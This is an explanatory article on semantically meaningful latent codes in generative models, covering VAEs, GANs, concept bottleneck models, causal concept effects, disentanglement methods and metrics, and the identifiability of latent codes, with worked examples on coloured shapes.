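# Semantically meaningful latent codes in generative models, compared with concept explanations of general neural networks

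## Generative models, latent codes and two kinds of concept explanation

A generative model is a statistical model that produces new data resembling its training data, such as faces, speech, molecules or paragraphs of text. Many generative models start from a short list of random numbers, called the latent code, which a neural network turns into an image or a sentence. Each number in the list is a latent unit. In some models, a single unit stands for a property that people have a word for, such as the colour of an object or the age of a face. A person can then vary that number, hold the rest fixed and look at the resulting series of outputs, which researchers call a traversal. This explains the model in terms the person already understands. It can also help to explain a second model, such as a classifier that labels the generated images.

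Researchers also explain neural networks by taking one trained for an ordinary task, such as recognising animals, and searching its internal numbers for traces of properties like "striped" or "furry". Both kinds of explanation use concepts, meaning properties that a person recognises and can name. The survey chapter *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) contrasts the two approaches by the kind of model each needs.

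### Drawing data from a hidden code

A generative latent variable model treats each piece of data as the outcome of two random steps. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), a code $z$ comes from a prior distribution $p(z)$, and then the visible data $x$ come from a conditional distribution $p(x|z)$. For images, $x$ might be thousands of pixel values and $z$ perhaps ten numbers. The code is called latent, or hidden, because the dataset contains the images but not their codes. The prior is usually simple. In Kingma and Welling's main example, each latent unit independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. All the structure of the data therefore has to come from the decoder, the neural network that turns $z$ into a distribution over images in the second step.

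Two quantities matter for training and using such a model. One is the probability of an image under the model, which adds up the contributions of all possible codes:

$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The other is the posterior, $p(z|x) = p(x|z)\,p(z)/p(x)$, which gives the codes that could plausibly have produced a particular image. Explaining an existing photograph requires the posterior, because the photograph has no code attached. When the decoder is a neural network, neither quantity has a formula that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time.

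### The variational autoencoder and its bound

Kingma and Welling avoided this problem by training a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent unit $j$, and these define a bell-shaped distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes. The two networks together form a variational autoencoder (VAE). As Chen (2026) explains in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, a VAE maps each input to a distribution of plausible codes. An ordinary autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds its input, but it maps each input to a single point.

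Training adjusts both networks together to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left side is the quantity we would like to maximise but cannot compute. The first term on the right measures how probable the decoder makes the original image given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image, averaged over draws. This reconstruction term is high when the code carries enough information to rebuild the image.

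The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions, here the encoder's distribution for one image and the prior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Without this penalty, the encoder could map each training image to its own remote region, and a code drawn from the prior would probably be unlike any the decoder was trained on. The penalty keeps the codes of real images in the region the prior covers, which is why new samples look like real images.

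With bell curves on both sides the penalty has an exact formula, a sum over latent units:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

A unit with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it also carries no information about the image. If the encoder instead gives an image $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$, that unit adds about 3.8 to the penalty, which improves the bound only if the reconstruction term rises by more than that. The bound therefore discourages the encoder from storing information that doesn't improve reconstruction enough. Much of the research on disentangled codes, in which each unit responds to at most one property that varied in the data, begins by changing this penalty.

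The gap between the two sides of the bound equals the divergence between $q(z|x)$ and the true posterior, so for a given decoder a higher bound means a better encoder. Training uses gradient descent, but gradients cannot pass directly through a random draw. Kingma and Welling therefore write the draw as $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard noise from outside the network, so that the gradient can pass through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. They call this reparameterisation.

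Neither term of the bound involves human vocabulary, so a VAE can reach an excellent bound with a code in which no unit matches any word. Chen notes that VAEs are no longer the dominant kind of generative model but remain conceptually central, and for work on meaningful codes they have the practical advantage of coming with an encoder.

### Adversarial networks and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also turns a random code $z$ into an image. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes its training as a game between two players. A discriminator network learns to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Chen points out that this procedure learns no posterior over $z$, so a person can traverse a GAN's code but needs another method to find the code of a given photograph.

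Diffusion models generate by removing noise. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a fixed process adds a little random noise to an image a thousand times over, until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. This too is formally a latent variable model with a variational bound, but its hidden variables are the noisy images themselves, each as large as the original, which leaves no short list of numbers for anyone to name. (Stable Diffusion and similar systems run the process in the compressed space of an autoencoder, which is smaller, though nothing in that makes its coordinates meaningful.)

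### Classifiers, activations and concept bottlenecks

A classifier $f$ goes the other way, from data to a label. For an input $x$, the output $f(x)$ is a score for each class, or a single score when there are only two. A neural network computes this output in layers, and the numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Yeh and colleagues write $f^{[\ell]}(x)$ for the activations of layer $\ell$. The layers between input and output are hidden layers. In a general network, meaning one with no part designed to represent named concepts, nobody assigns a meaning to the hidden layers' activations. "Striped" might correspond to one number, to a direction across hundreds of them (a concept vector), or to nothing.

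Some designers build named concepts into the model from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a radiologist who grades arthritis with the help of a network and wants to know whether the network's grade would change if there were no bone spur. This question is well defined for a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named concepts from the x-ray and then predicts the grade from that list alone. The classifier is $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts the concepts and $h$ predicts the grade from them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for these models, calls the components of $g$ concept detectors and calls $h$ the front-end model. Training requires inputs with both concept annotations and labels, but the trained model needs only the input. Almost any network can be turned into a concept bottleneck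 model by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training loss that ties each unit to its concept.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 data points from a knee x-ray study, with 10 clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not increase the error in the predicted grade, which was between 0.418 and 0.435, depending on how they trained the two parts, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, 19.9% to 24.3% of species predictions were wrong, against 17.5% for a standard network. The best bird result came from training both parts jointly, but this lets the species error reshape the concept predictions, which is a drawback if the concepts are supposed to keep their meaning.

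The design is attractive because a user can overwrite a concept. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she sets that entry to "absent" and $h$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts in this way raised accuracy substantially. They also tried to predict the same concepts from a standard network using linear probes, which are simple models fitted to its activations. The probes had 9.3% error on bird attributes, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. However, overwriting makes sense only if the predicted concept tracks the real one. Accuracy on held-out data gives an estimate of how well it does, but the estimate is too high if those data share the accidental correlations of the training set.

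### Observing and intervening

Overwriting a concept differs from selecting cases where it already has a certain value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which tends to make her eat bananas and also tends to give her migraines. The bananas don't affect her migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on a day when she happens to eat a banana and about 0.12 on a day when she doesn't. If somebody makes her eat a banana or stops her from eating one, regardless of her potassium, the chance is 0.26 in both cases.

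The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases observed to have $X = x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ after an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the intervention as surgery on the causal model, which replaces the rule that normally determines $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other rule alone. A banana is evidence about potassium when it is observed but not when it is enforced, because the surgery has cut the link between the two.

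Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, brought this notation to classifiers. If most street photographs with bicycles also contain cars, a method that looks only at correlations may report "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle", even when the classifier pays cars no attention. The direct test is to edit the cars out and run the classifier again. Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0) as

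$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The formula is hard to apply because someone has to produce the edited images. When the experimenters control how the images are made, they can change one concept exactly. Otherwise, Goyal and colleagues approximate the process with a VAE that takes the concept as an extra input. They warn that the VAE can learn the correlation that the test is meant to remove, for instance by drawing cars whenever it draws a bicycle. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is false for concepts that exclude each other.

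Goyal and colleagues change the concept in the image, so the classifier sees a new image, whereas a user of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model leaves the image alone and changes the model's entry for the concept. Koh and colleagues state that this does not show what would happen if the concept changed in reality. For example, swelling may predict arthritis well, and correcting the model's entry for swelling may improve its grading of arthritis, even if swelling does not cause arthritis. A traversal also intervenes, but on a latent unit of the generator. This amounts to an intervention on a concept only if the unit represents that concept and nothing else.

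### The distinction of 2022

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful latent variables are similar in spirit to concepts. But they write that these variables are tied to "bespoke generative models or specially designed neural networks", whereas concept explanations could in principle apply to general neural networks.

Yeh and colleagues put two rather different kinds of model on the bespoke side: generative models such as the VAE, whose latent units people try to connect with concepts, and self-interpretable classifiers, whose variables are meaningful by design. Among the self-interpretable classifiers, they mention an image classifier that relates its latent variables to representative patches of training images, and concept whitening, a module that replaces a standard normalisation step inside a network. The concept bottleneck model belongs with them by construction, although Yeh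 and colleagues discuss it elsewhere in the chapter, as a new model that one trains to make intervention possible.

A generative model produces an image $x$, so one can change a unit and see how the image changes. A self-interpretable classifier produces only a label, so one can change a concept and read the new score, but there is no image to inspect. Its concepts also explain only its own predictions, while a generative model can supply test images for any classifier that accepts them.

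According to Yeh and colleagues, self-interpretable models do not need the common assumption that concepts lie along straight directions in a layer's activations, but they cannot be applied post hoc, that is, to an arbitrary model after its training. Concept vectors can, but they rely on that assumption. This is a reasonable first distinction, though much of it holds only in principle, and CaCE fits it poorly. Goyal and colleagues use CaCE to explain a classifier that needs no special design, but outside controlled settings they need a purpose-built generative model. Whether the distinction holds depends on what each method assumes about the model it explains.

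### An example with coloured shapes

A small artificial example makes these assumptions easier to check. Yeh and colleagues describe a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, and a model that responds only to colour. Plain shapes can illustrate the same point and leave less room for dispute. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of images of squares and circles, each either red or blue, and that 90% of the squares are red and 90% of the circles are blue. Shape and colour are the generative factors, meaning the properties that varied when the images were made, and both are also concepts that anyone can name.

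The classifier $f$ is supposed to recognise squares, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the label "square". But it has learned only colour, so it outputs 0.9 for every red image and 0.1 for every blue one, whatever the shape.

| Image | Share of the collection | Output of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 45% | 0.9 |
| Blue square | 5% | 0.1 |
| Red circle | 5% | 0.9 |
| Blue circle | 45% | 0.1 |

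Goyal and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly the same design, in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, their network learned to classify the bars by orientation and not by colour. In the classifier of coloured shapes, by contrast, colour affects the output and shape does not. Because this classifier's rule is fully known, explanations can be checked against it. A method that reports "square" as a reason for a high score is wrong, because it is reporting a correlation in the collection rather than a property of the classifier.

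## Disentanglement, or one latent unit for each factor

The collection of coloured shapes has two generative factors, so a code with two latent units would ideally record the shape in one unit and the colour in the other. Researchers call such a code disentangled. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, use the common definition, in which each unit responds to changes in one generative factor and hardly at all to changes in the others. Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be the factors behind an image and let $z_j$ be the value that the encoder gives to unit $j$. The code is disentangled if every $z_j$ depends on at most one $v_k$.

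A code whose units never change also meets this definition, although it is useless. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, therefore add two requirements. A code is complete if each factor is captured by a single unit, and it is informative if one can accurately predict the factors from it. Completeness is not always achievable. For example, an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, which a single unit with a bell-shaped prior cannot represent well, so trained models tend to spread the angle over several units that resemble its sine and cosine.

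### Independence and separate change

Disentanglement is different from statistical independence. In the collection of coloured shapes, shape and colour are strongly dependent, because 90% of red images show squares. But a red square repainted blue is still a square. If the dependence comes only from how the collection was assembled, then $P(\text{square} \mid \text{red}) = 0.9$ while $P(\text{square} \mid do(\text{red})) = 0.5$.

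*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a robot handles 3D-printed objects and the printers can make certain shapes only in certain colours. The paper calls a data-generating process disentangled when no factor causes another. The factors may still be correlated if they share outside causes, such as the printers.

The units of a code can likewise be dependent even though each responds to only one factor. Suppose a shape unit is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and a colour unit is +1 for red and −1 for blue. If shape and colour have a correlation of 0.8, the two units do too, although the code is disentangled.

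Another code replaces the shape unit with a "match" unit, which is +1 for the common combinations (red squares and blue circles) and −1 for the rare ones. This code loses no information, because colour and match together determine the shape. Its units are also statistically independent, since match is +1 for 90% of the red images and 90% of the blue ones. But changing either the shape or the colour alone flips the match unit, so the code is entangled. Higgins and colleagues make the general point that independent units learned by such methods often do not correspond to the generative factors.

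Looking for correlations would not expose the match unit, which is uncorrelated with shape and with colour. Suter and colleagues use an intervention instead. They fix one factor, change the others and measure how far the unit moves. For unit $j$ and factor $k$ fixed at the value $a$, the largest movement is

$$\Delta_j(a) = \max_b \Big|\, \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid do(v_k = a)] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid do(v_k = a,\, v_{\text{others}} = b)] \,\Big|$$

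They average this over the values of $a$, divide by the unit's largest possible deviation from its overall mean, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the other factors have no effect on the unit.

The colour unit scores 1, because changing the shape of a red image leaves it at +1. When the colour is fixed at red, the match unit has a mean of 0, since squares and circles are equally common overall, but it is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, a distance of 1 from that mean. Its mean over the whole collection is 0.8, so the largest possible deviation is 1.8, and the score is $1 - 1/1.8 \approx 0.44$. Fixing the shape instead gives the same result. Suter and colleagues also show how to estimate the score by reweighting labelled data, without new interventions, provided that no factor causes another. This requires the rare combinations to occur in the data, as they do here.

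### Penalties that encourage disentanglement

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed several ways to obtain disentangled codes from unlabelled data. The simplest is the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues, which multiplies the KL penalty of an ordinary VAE by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta = 4$, storing information in a unit improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than four times the KL divergence it adds. The model therefore has to encode images using little information. The prior also treats the units as independent, so a heavier penalty pushes the codes towards independence. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that if the data come from independent factors, the most efficient code will give each factor its own unit.

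A β-VAE trained on photographs of celebrities with $\beta = 250$ had units for skin colour and image saturation. On the same photographs, an ordinary VAE mixed the direction of the face with emotion, glasses and gender. However, another β-VAE unit changed an elderly man into a younger woman, which most people would call a change in two properties. The heavier penalty also makes reconstructions worse, because the code can hold less detail.

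To see which part of the penalty helps, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split it into three terms. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information the code contains about the image, so penalising it worsens reconstruction. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the units are statistically independent. The final sum keeps each unit's distribution close to its prior. A β-VAE increases the weight of all three terms, although only the total correlation directly measures dependence between units.

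Chen, Li and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by $\beta$. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed an equivalent objective, called FactorVAE, which subtracts an extra penalty from the ordinary VAE bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

This is the β-TCVAE objective with $\gamma = \beta - 1$. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly during training. Kim and Mnih shuffle each unit's values separately across a batch of codes, which removes any dependence between units but keeps each unit's distribution. A discriminator network learns to tell the original codes from the shuffled ones, and its outputs give an estimate of the total correlation. The β-TCVAE estimates the total correlation from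 weighted samples within a batch and needs no extra network.

Both papers report more disentanglement than a β-VAE for the same loss of quality. Chen, Li and colleagues also found that removing the penalty on $I(x;z)$ made no significant difference.

But a low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that it is zero for a code that ignores the image. If the factors are correlated, the penalty can favour an entangled code over a disentangled one. For the coloured shapes, the code with a shape unit and a colour unit has a total correlation of 0.53 bits, while the entangled code with a colour unit and a match unit has zero. Kim and Mnih assume independent factors and acknowledge that this assumption suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

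### InfoGAN

A GAN has no encoder and no KL penalty, so it needs a different approach. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divide the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a short code $c$, which is meant to carry the nameable properties. A standard GAN is free to ignore $c$. InfoGAN therefore rewards mutual information between $c$ and the generated image $G(z,c)$. Computing this exactly requires the posterior over codes, so an additional network $Q$ learns to guess the code from the image, which gives a lower bound:

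$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid G(z,c))\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I\big(c;\, G(z,c)\big)$$

Here $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, a constant because its distribution is fixed. If $V(D,G)$ is the usual GAN objective, with discriminator $D$, training solves

$$\min_{G,Q}\,\max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I$$

so the generator benefits from producing images from which $Q$ can recover the code.

For handwritten digits, Chen, Duan and colleagues chose a code with one ten-valued categorical unit and two continuous units. The bound for the categorical unit quickly reached its maximum of about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Matching each of the unit's values to a digit after training gave a classifier with 5% error, although training used no labels. One continuous unit controlled the digit's slant and the other its width.

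The result is impressive, but choosing a ten-way category uses the knowledge that there are ten digits. The mutual information term also measures only whether $Q$ can recover the code, which it could do even if every unit changed several properties at once. Higgins and colleagues note that InfoGAN is sensitive to the choice of prior and the number of code units.

### Why a VAE prefers particular axes

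Making the units independent does not ensure that each one encodes a single factor. A standard normal prior is unchanged by rotation, so one can rotate all the codes by 45 degrees and have the decoder rotate them back. The images stay the same, but every unit is now a mixture of two old ones. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that the VAE bound would also stay the same if the encoder could output any normal distribution. In practice, the encoder adds noise to each unit independently, with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which is called a diagonal posterior. Designers probably chose it for convenience, but it makes the bound better for some axes than for others.

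Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a linear decoder that turns two units into three output numbers. Increasing the first unit by 1 changes the output by $(4, -3, 5)$, and increasing the second by 1 changes it by $(1, 1, -1)$. The squared lengths of these vectors are 50 and 3, so noise in the code adds an average squared error of

$$50\sigma_1^2 + 3\sigma_2^2$$

The KL penalty discourages small standard deviations, which in effect limits the encoder's total precision. Suppose this limit fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ at 1. The lowest possible error is then about 24.5, reached by giving more precision to the first unit, which affects the output more. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5. The two units now affect the output almost equally, so favouring one helps little, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4.

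In general, the lowest error depends on the product of the two lengths, and this product is smallest when the units change the output in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method for summarising data, also finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. With a linear decoder, the VAE finds the same directions. For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of the result, assuming that the encoder either records a unit precisely or leaves it as pure noise. This assumption held approximately in their models for more than 90% of training.

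They tested the explanation by removing the diagonal restriction. On dSprites, a standard dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes, the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE fell from 0.33 out of 1 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. The restriction clearly matters, though even the higher score is modest.

The preferred axes depend on how strongly each direction changes the pixels, not on whether people can name it. They match the generative factors only if the factors change the output in roughly perpendicular directions and by different amounts. If two factors have equally strong effects, the axes are not uniquely determined. This is consistent with an impossibility theorem from the same year, which shows that unlabelled data cannot guarantee a disentangled code without further assumptions.

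### Scoring a code

Researchers first judged disentanglement by looking at traversals, which is slow and subjective. If they know the generative factors, as they do for synthetic images, they can compute a score instead. Higgins and colleagues generated pairs of images that share one factor, averaged the differences between their codes, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on this test although its code captured only position and size, not orientation. The classifier had learned to choose orientation whenever the pairs shared none of the other factors.

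The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen, Li and colleagues asks how much more the best unit reveals about a factor than the runner-up does:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big( I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j \neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k) \Big)$$

Here $j(k)$ is the unit with the most information about factor $k$, and dividing by the entropy $H(v_k)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The table shows this calculation for the entangled code of the coloured shapes.

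| Unit | Information about shape | Information about colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Match | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. In the entangled code, the gap is 0.53 for shape and 1 for colour, so the MIG is about 0.77. In the disentangled code, each factor's own unit carries 1 bit about it, but the other unit carries 0.53 bits because the factors are correlated. Both gaps are therefore 0.47, as is the MIG, so the entangled code gets the higher score. In a balanced collection, with 25% of each combination, the disentangled code would score 1 and the entangled one 0.5.

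Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a model to predict each factor from the code and record how important each unit was for each prediction. If $P_{ik}$ is the share of unit $i$'s importance that belongs to factor $k$, the unit's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ik}\log_K P_{ik}$$

This score equals 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors, a unit with 90% of its importance on colour and 10% on shape scores 0.53. The overall score is an average weighted by each unit's importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the units that predict each factor, and informativeness is the prediction error.

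The disentanglement score depends on the kind of predictor. On images of a teapot, Eastwood and Williams measured 0.67 for a VAE and 0.66 for a β-VAE with a linear predictor. With random forests, which can capture nonlinear relations, the scores were 0.86 for the VAE and 0.90 for the β-VAE. InfoGAN scored highest with both predictors. However, Chen, Li and colleagues found that their β-TCVAE consistently scored higher than InfoGAN on the MIG.

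The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is simpler. To compute it as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes, one correlates every unit with every factor, pairs units with factors so that the total correlation is as large as possible, and averages the correlations over the pairs, ignoring signs. On the coloured shapes, the disentangled code has an MCC of 1 and the entangled one 0.5, so here the MCC, unlike the MIG, ranks them correctly.

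Such disagreements are common. In a test reported in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a rotated code scored 0.96 on Higgins and colleagues' measure but 0.17 on the MIG. Suter and colleagues found that a β-TCVAE ranked first of five models on their interventional score and last on a version of DCI. They also found that a unit that seemed to represent size was in the top 18% of 50 units on the DCI measure and in the top third on one based on mutual information. But changing the object's position or orientation changed the unit's value considerably, and its interventional score was in the bottom 4%.

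### How the scores mislead

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined why these scores fail. They drew factors at random and turned them into codes with their own formulas rather than trained encoders, so they knew in advance how good each code was. Any wrong score therefore came from the measure, not from training. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. Besides DCI and the MCC, they tested $R^2$, the share of the factors' variation that a predictor can recover from the whole code.

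Correlated factors inflate the MCC. Suppose two units mix shape and colour by recording $2s + c$ and $s + 2c$, where $s$ and $c$ are the values (+1 or −1) for shape and colour. Their MCC is 0.89 in a balanced collection but 0.98 in the original collection, where the factors have a correlation of 0.8. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC can approach 1 for mixed codes as the correlation grows. DCI has the opposite problem and falls close to zero even for moderate mixing. $R^2$ is unaffected by the correlation, but it does not distinguish a disentangled code from a linear mixture, because both allow perfect prediction.

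The MCC also doesn't measure lost information. When a code kept only one of ten independent factors, the MCC was still 1, because it covers only the pairs that can be formed. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of missing factors. Leaving out a factor does no harm if it can be calculated from the others, as the voltage in a circuit can be from current and resistance. None of the scores accounted for this kind of redundancy, in which one factor depends jointly on two others.

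Having more units than factors causes further errors in disentanglement scores. As the number of units in a linearly mixed code rose from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, its DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80, although the code was no less mixed. When each factor was instead split among its own units, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although each factor remained fully recoverable.

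Perhaps most worryingly, random numbers unrelated to the factors had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples. With many units and few samples, some unit will correlate with each factor by chance, and the MCC is based on those units. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable once the number of units exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A language model layer with 4,096 activations, tested on a few hundred labelled examples, is far beyond this limit.

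These problems affect current research, because 25 of the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed from 2020 to 2025 used the MCC, compared with nine for $R^2$ and two for DCI. They could not determine from their constructed codes how many published results are wrong, and they did not study discrete factors or encoders with random outputs. Their main recommendation, which is easy to follow, is that researchers also report the score of a random code with the same number of units and samples.

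### What replaced the early methods

The β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and InfoGAN are now mainly of historical interest, though newer papers use some of them as baselines. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, includes the β-VAE among several baselines. Some successors changed the architecture. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) compares FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE with a method that relies on the structure of the network and one that uses a transformer.

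In a larger change, later methods stopped relying on independence alone. As Joshi and colleagues describe, they also use additional information about each example, the order of events in time, or the assumption that each factor directly influences only a few others. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses the fact that most factors change little from one video frame to the next, while a few occasionally change a lot. It proves that, under its assumptions and without noise, a perfectly trained model recovers the factors. Causal representation learning, a related field, also requires the recovered factors to respond predictably to interventions.

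Other researchers now look for separate factors inside already trained networks. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) does this for language models and evaluates the learned codes with the MCC.

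## Identifiability, or whether the data determine the latent code

A VAE prefers certain axes because of how its designers restrict the encoder, which leaves open whether the images themselves could settle the matter. Suppose someone had unlimited images and a model that reproduced their distribution perfectly. The latent code is identifiable if all the models that do this, within a stated class, give each image the same code, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the units. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the strictest form of the condition as

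$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \ \text{ for all } x \;\Longrightarrow\; \theta = \theta'$$

where $\theta$ covers both the prior and the decoder. Training can at best achieve the equality on the left. But a person who names a unit needs the one on the right, since models with the same $p(x)$ can have different posteriors $p(z|x)$.

Most theorems guarantee recovery only up to some class of transformations. Joshi and colleagues list three common classes. Reordering and rescaling the units keeps one factor per unit, as does passing each unit through its own invertible function. The third class, affine maps, can add units together, so a code that is identifiable only up to an affine map may still be entangled.

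### Rotating a Gaussian code

Khemakhem and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rotation. Suppose a decoder $g$ draws a disc from two independent standard normal units, with $z_1$ controlling its size and $z_2$ its brightness. A second code rotates the first by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

As a rotation does not change the prior, the new units are also independent and standard normal. A second decoder undoes the rotation and then applies the first decoder:

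$$g'(z_1', z_2') = g\!\left(\frac{z_1' + z_2'}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{z_2' - z_1'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

A disc with the code (1, 0) in the first model has the code (0.71, 0.71) in the second, and each decoder draws the same disc from its own code. The two models produce every image with the same probability, so more images of discs would not help anyone choose between them. But each unit in the second model gets half of its variance from size and half from brightness. Raising $z_1'$ by 1 raises the size value by 0.71 and lowers the brightness value by 0.71, so a traversal shows discs that grow and darken together.

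### The impossibility theorem

Normal distributions are unusual in being perfectly round, so one might hope that other distributions avoid the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that they do not. Their theorem has four premises:

- There are at least two factors.
- The factors are independent and continuous, with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$.
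- The learner has only images drawn from $p(x)$, without labels or other information.
- Nothing restricts the decoder $p(x|z)$.

Under these premises, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though $\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$. This condition on the derivatives means that changing any one factor changes every unit of the new code $f(z)$.

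The proof turns the general case into the Gaussian one. It replaces each factor with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then with the standard normal value that has this cumulative probability. Next, it multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. Finally, it reverses the earlier steps. If $F$ applies each factor's cumulative distribution function and $\Phi$ applies that of the standard normal distribution, the whole function is

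$$f(z) = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

For example, suppose both factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and an image has the values 0.84 and 0.50. These correspond to normal values of about 1 and 0, which the 45-degree rotation turns into 0.71 and 0.71. Converting back to uniform values gives the final code, 0.76 and 0.76. Only the multiplication by $A$ mixes the factors, and infinitely many matrices are suitable.

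Suppose a method finds a code that is disentangled with respect to $z$. The same code is entangled with respect to $f(z)$, and a world whose true factors were $f(z)$ would produce the same images, so the method must fail in one of the two worlds. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data.

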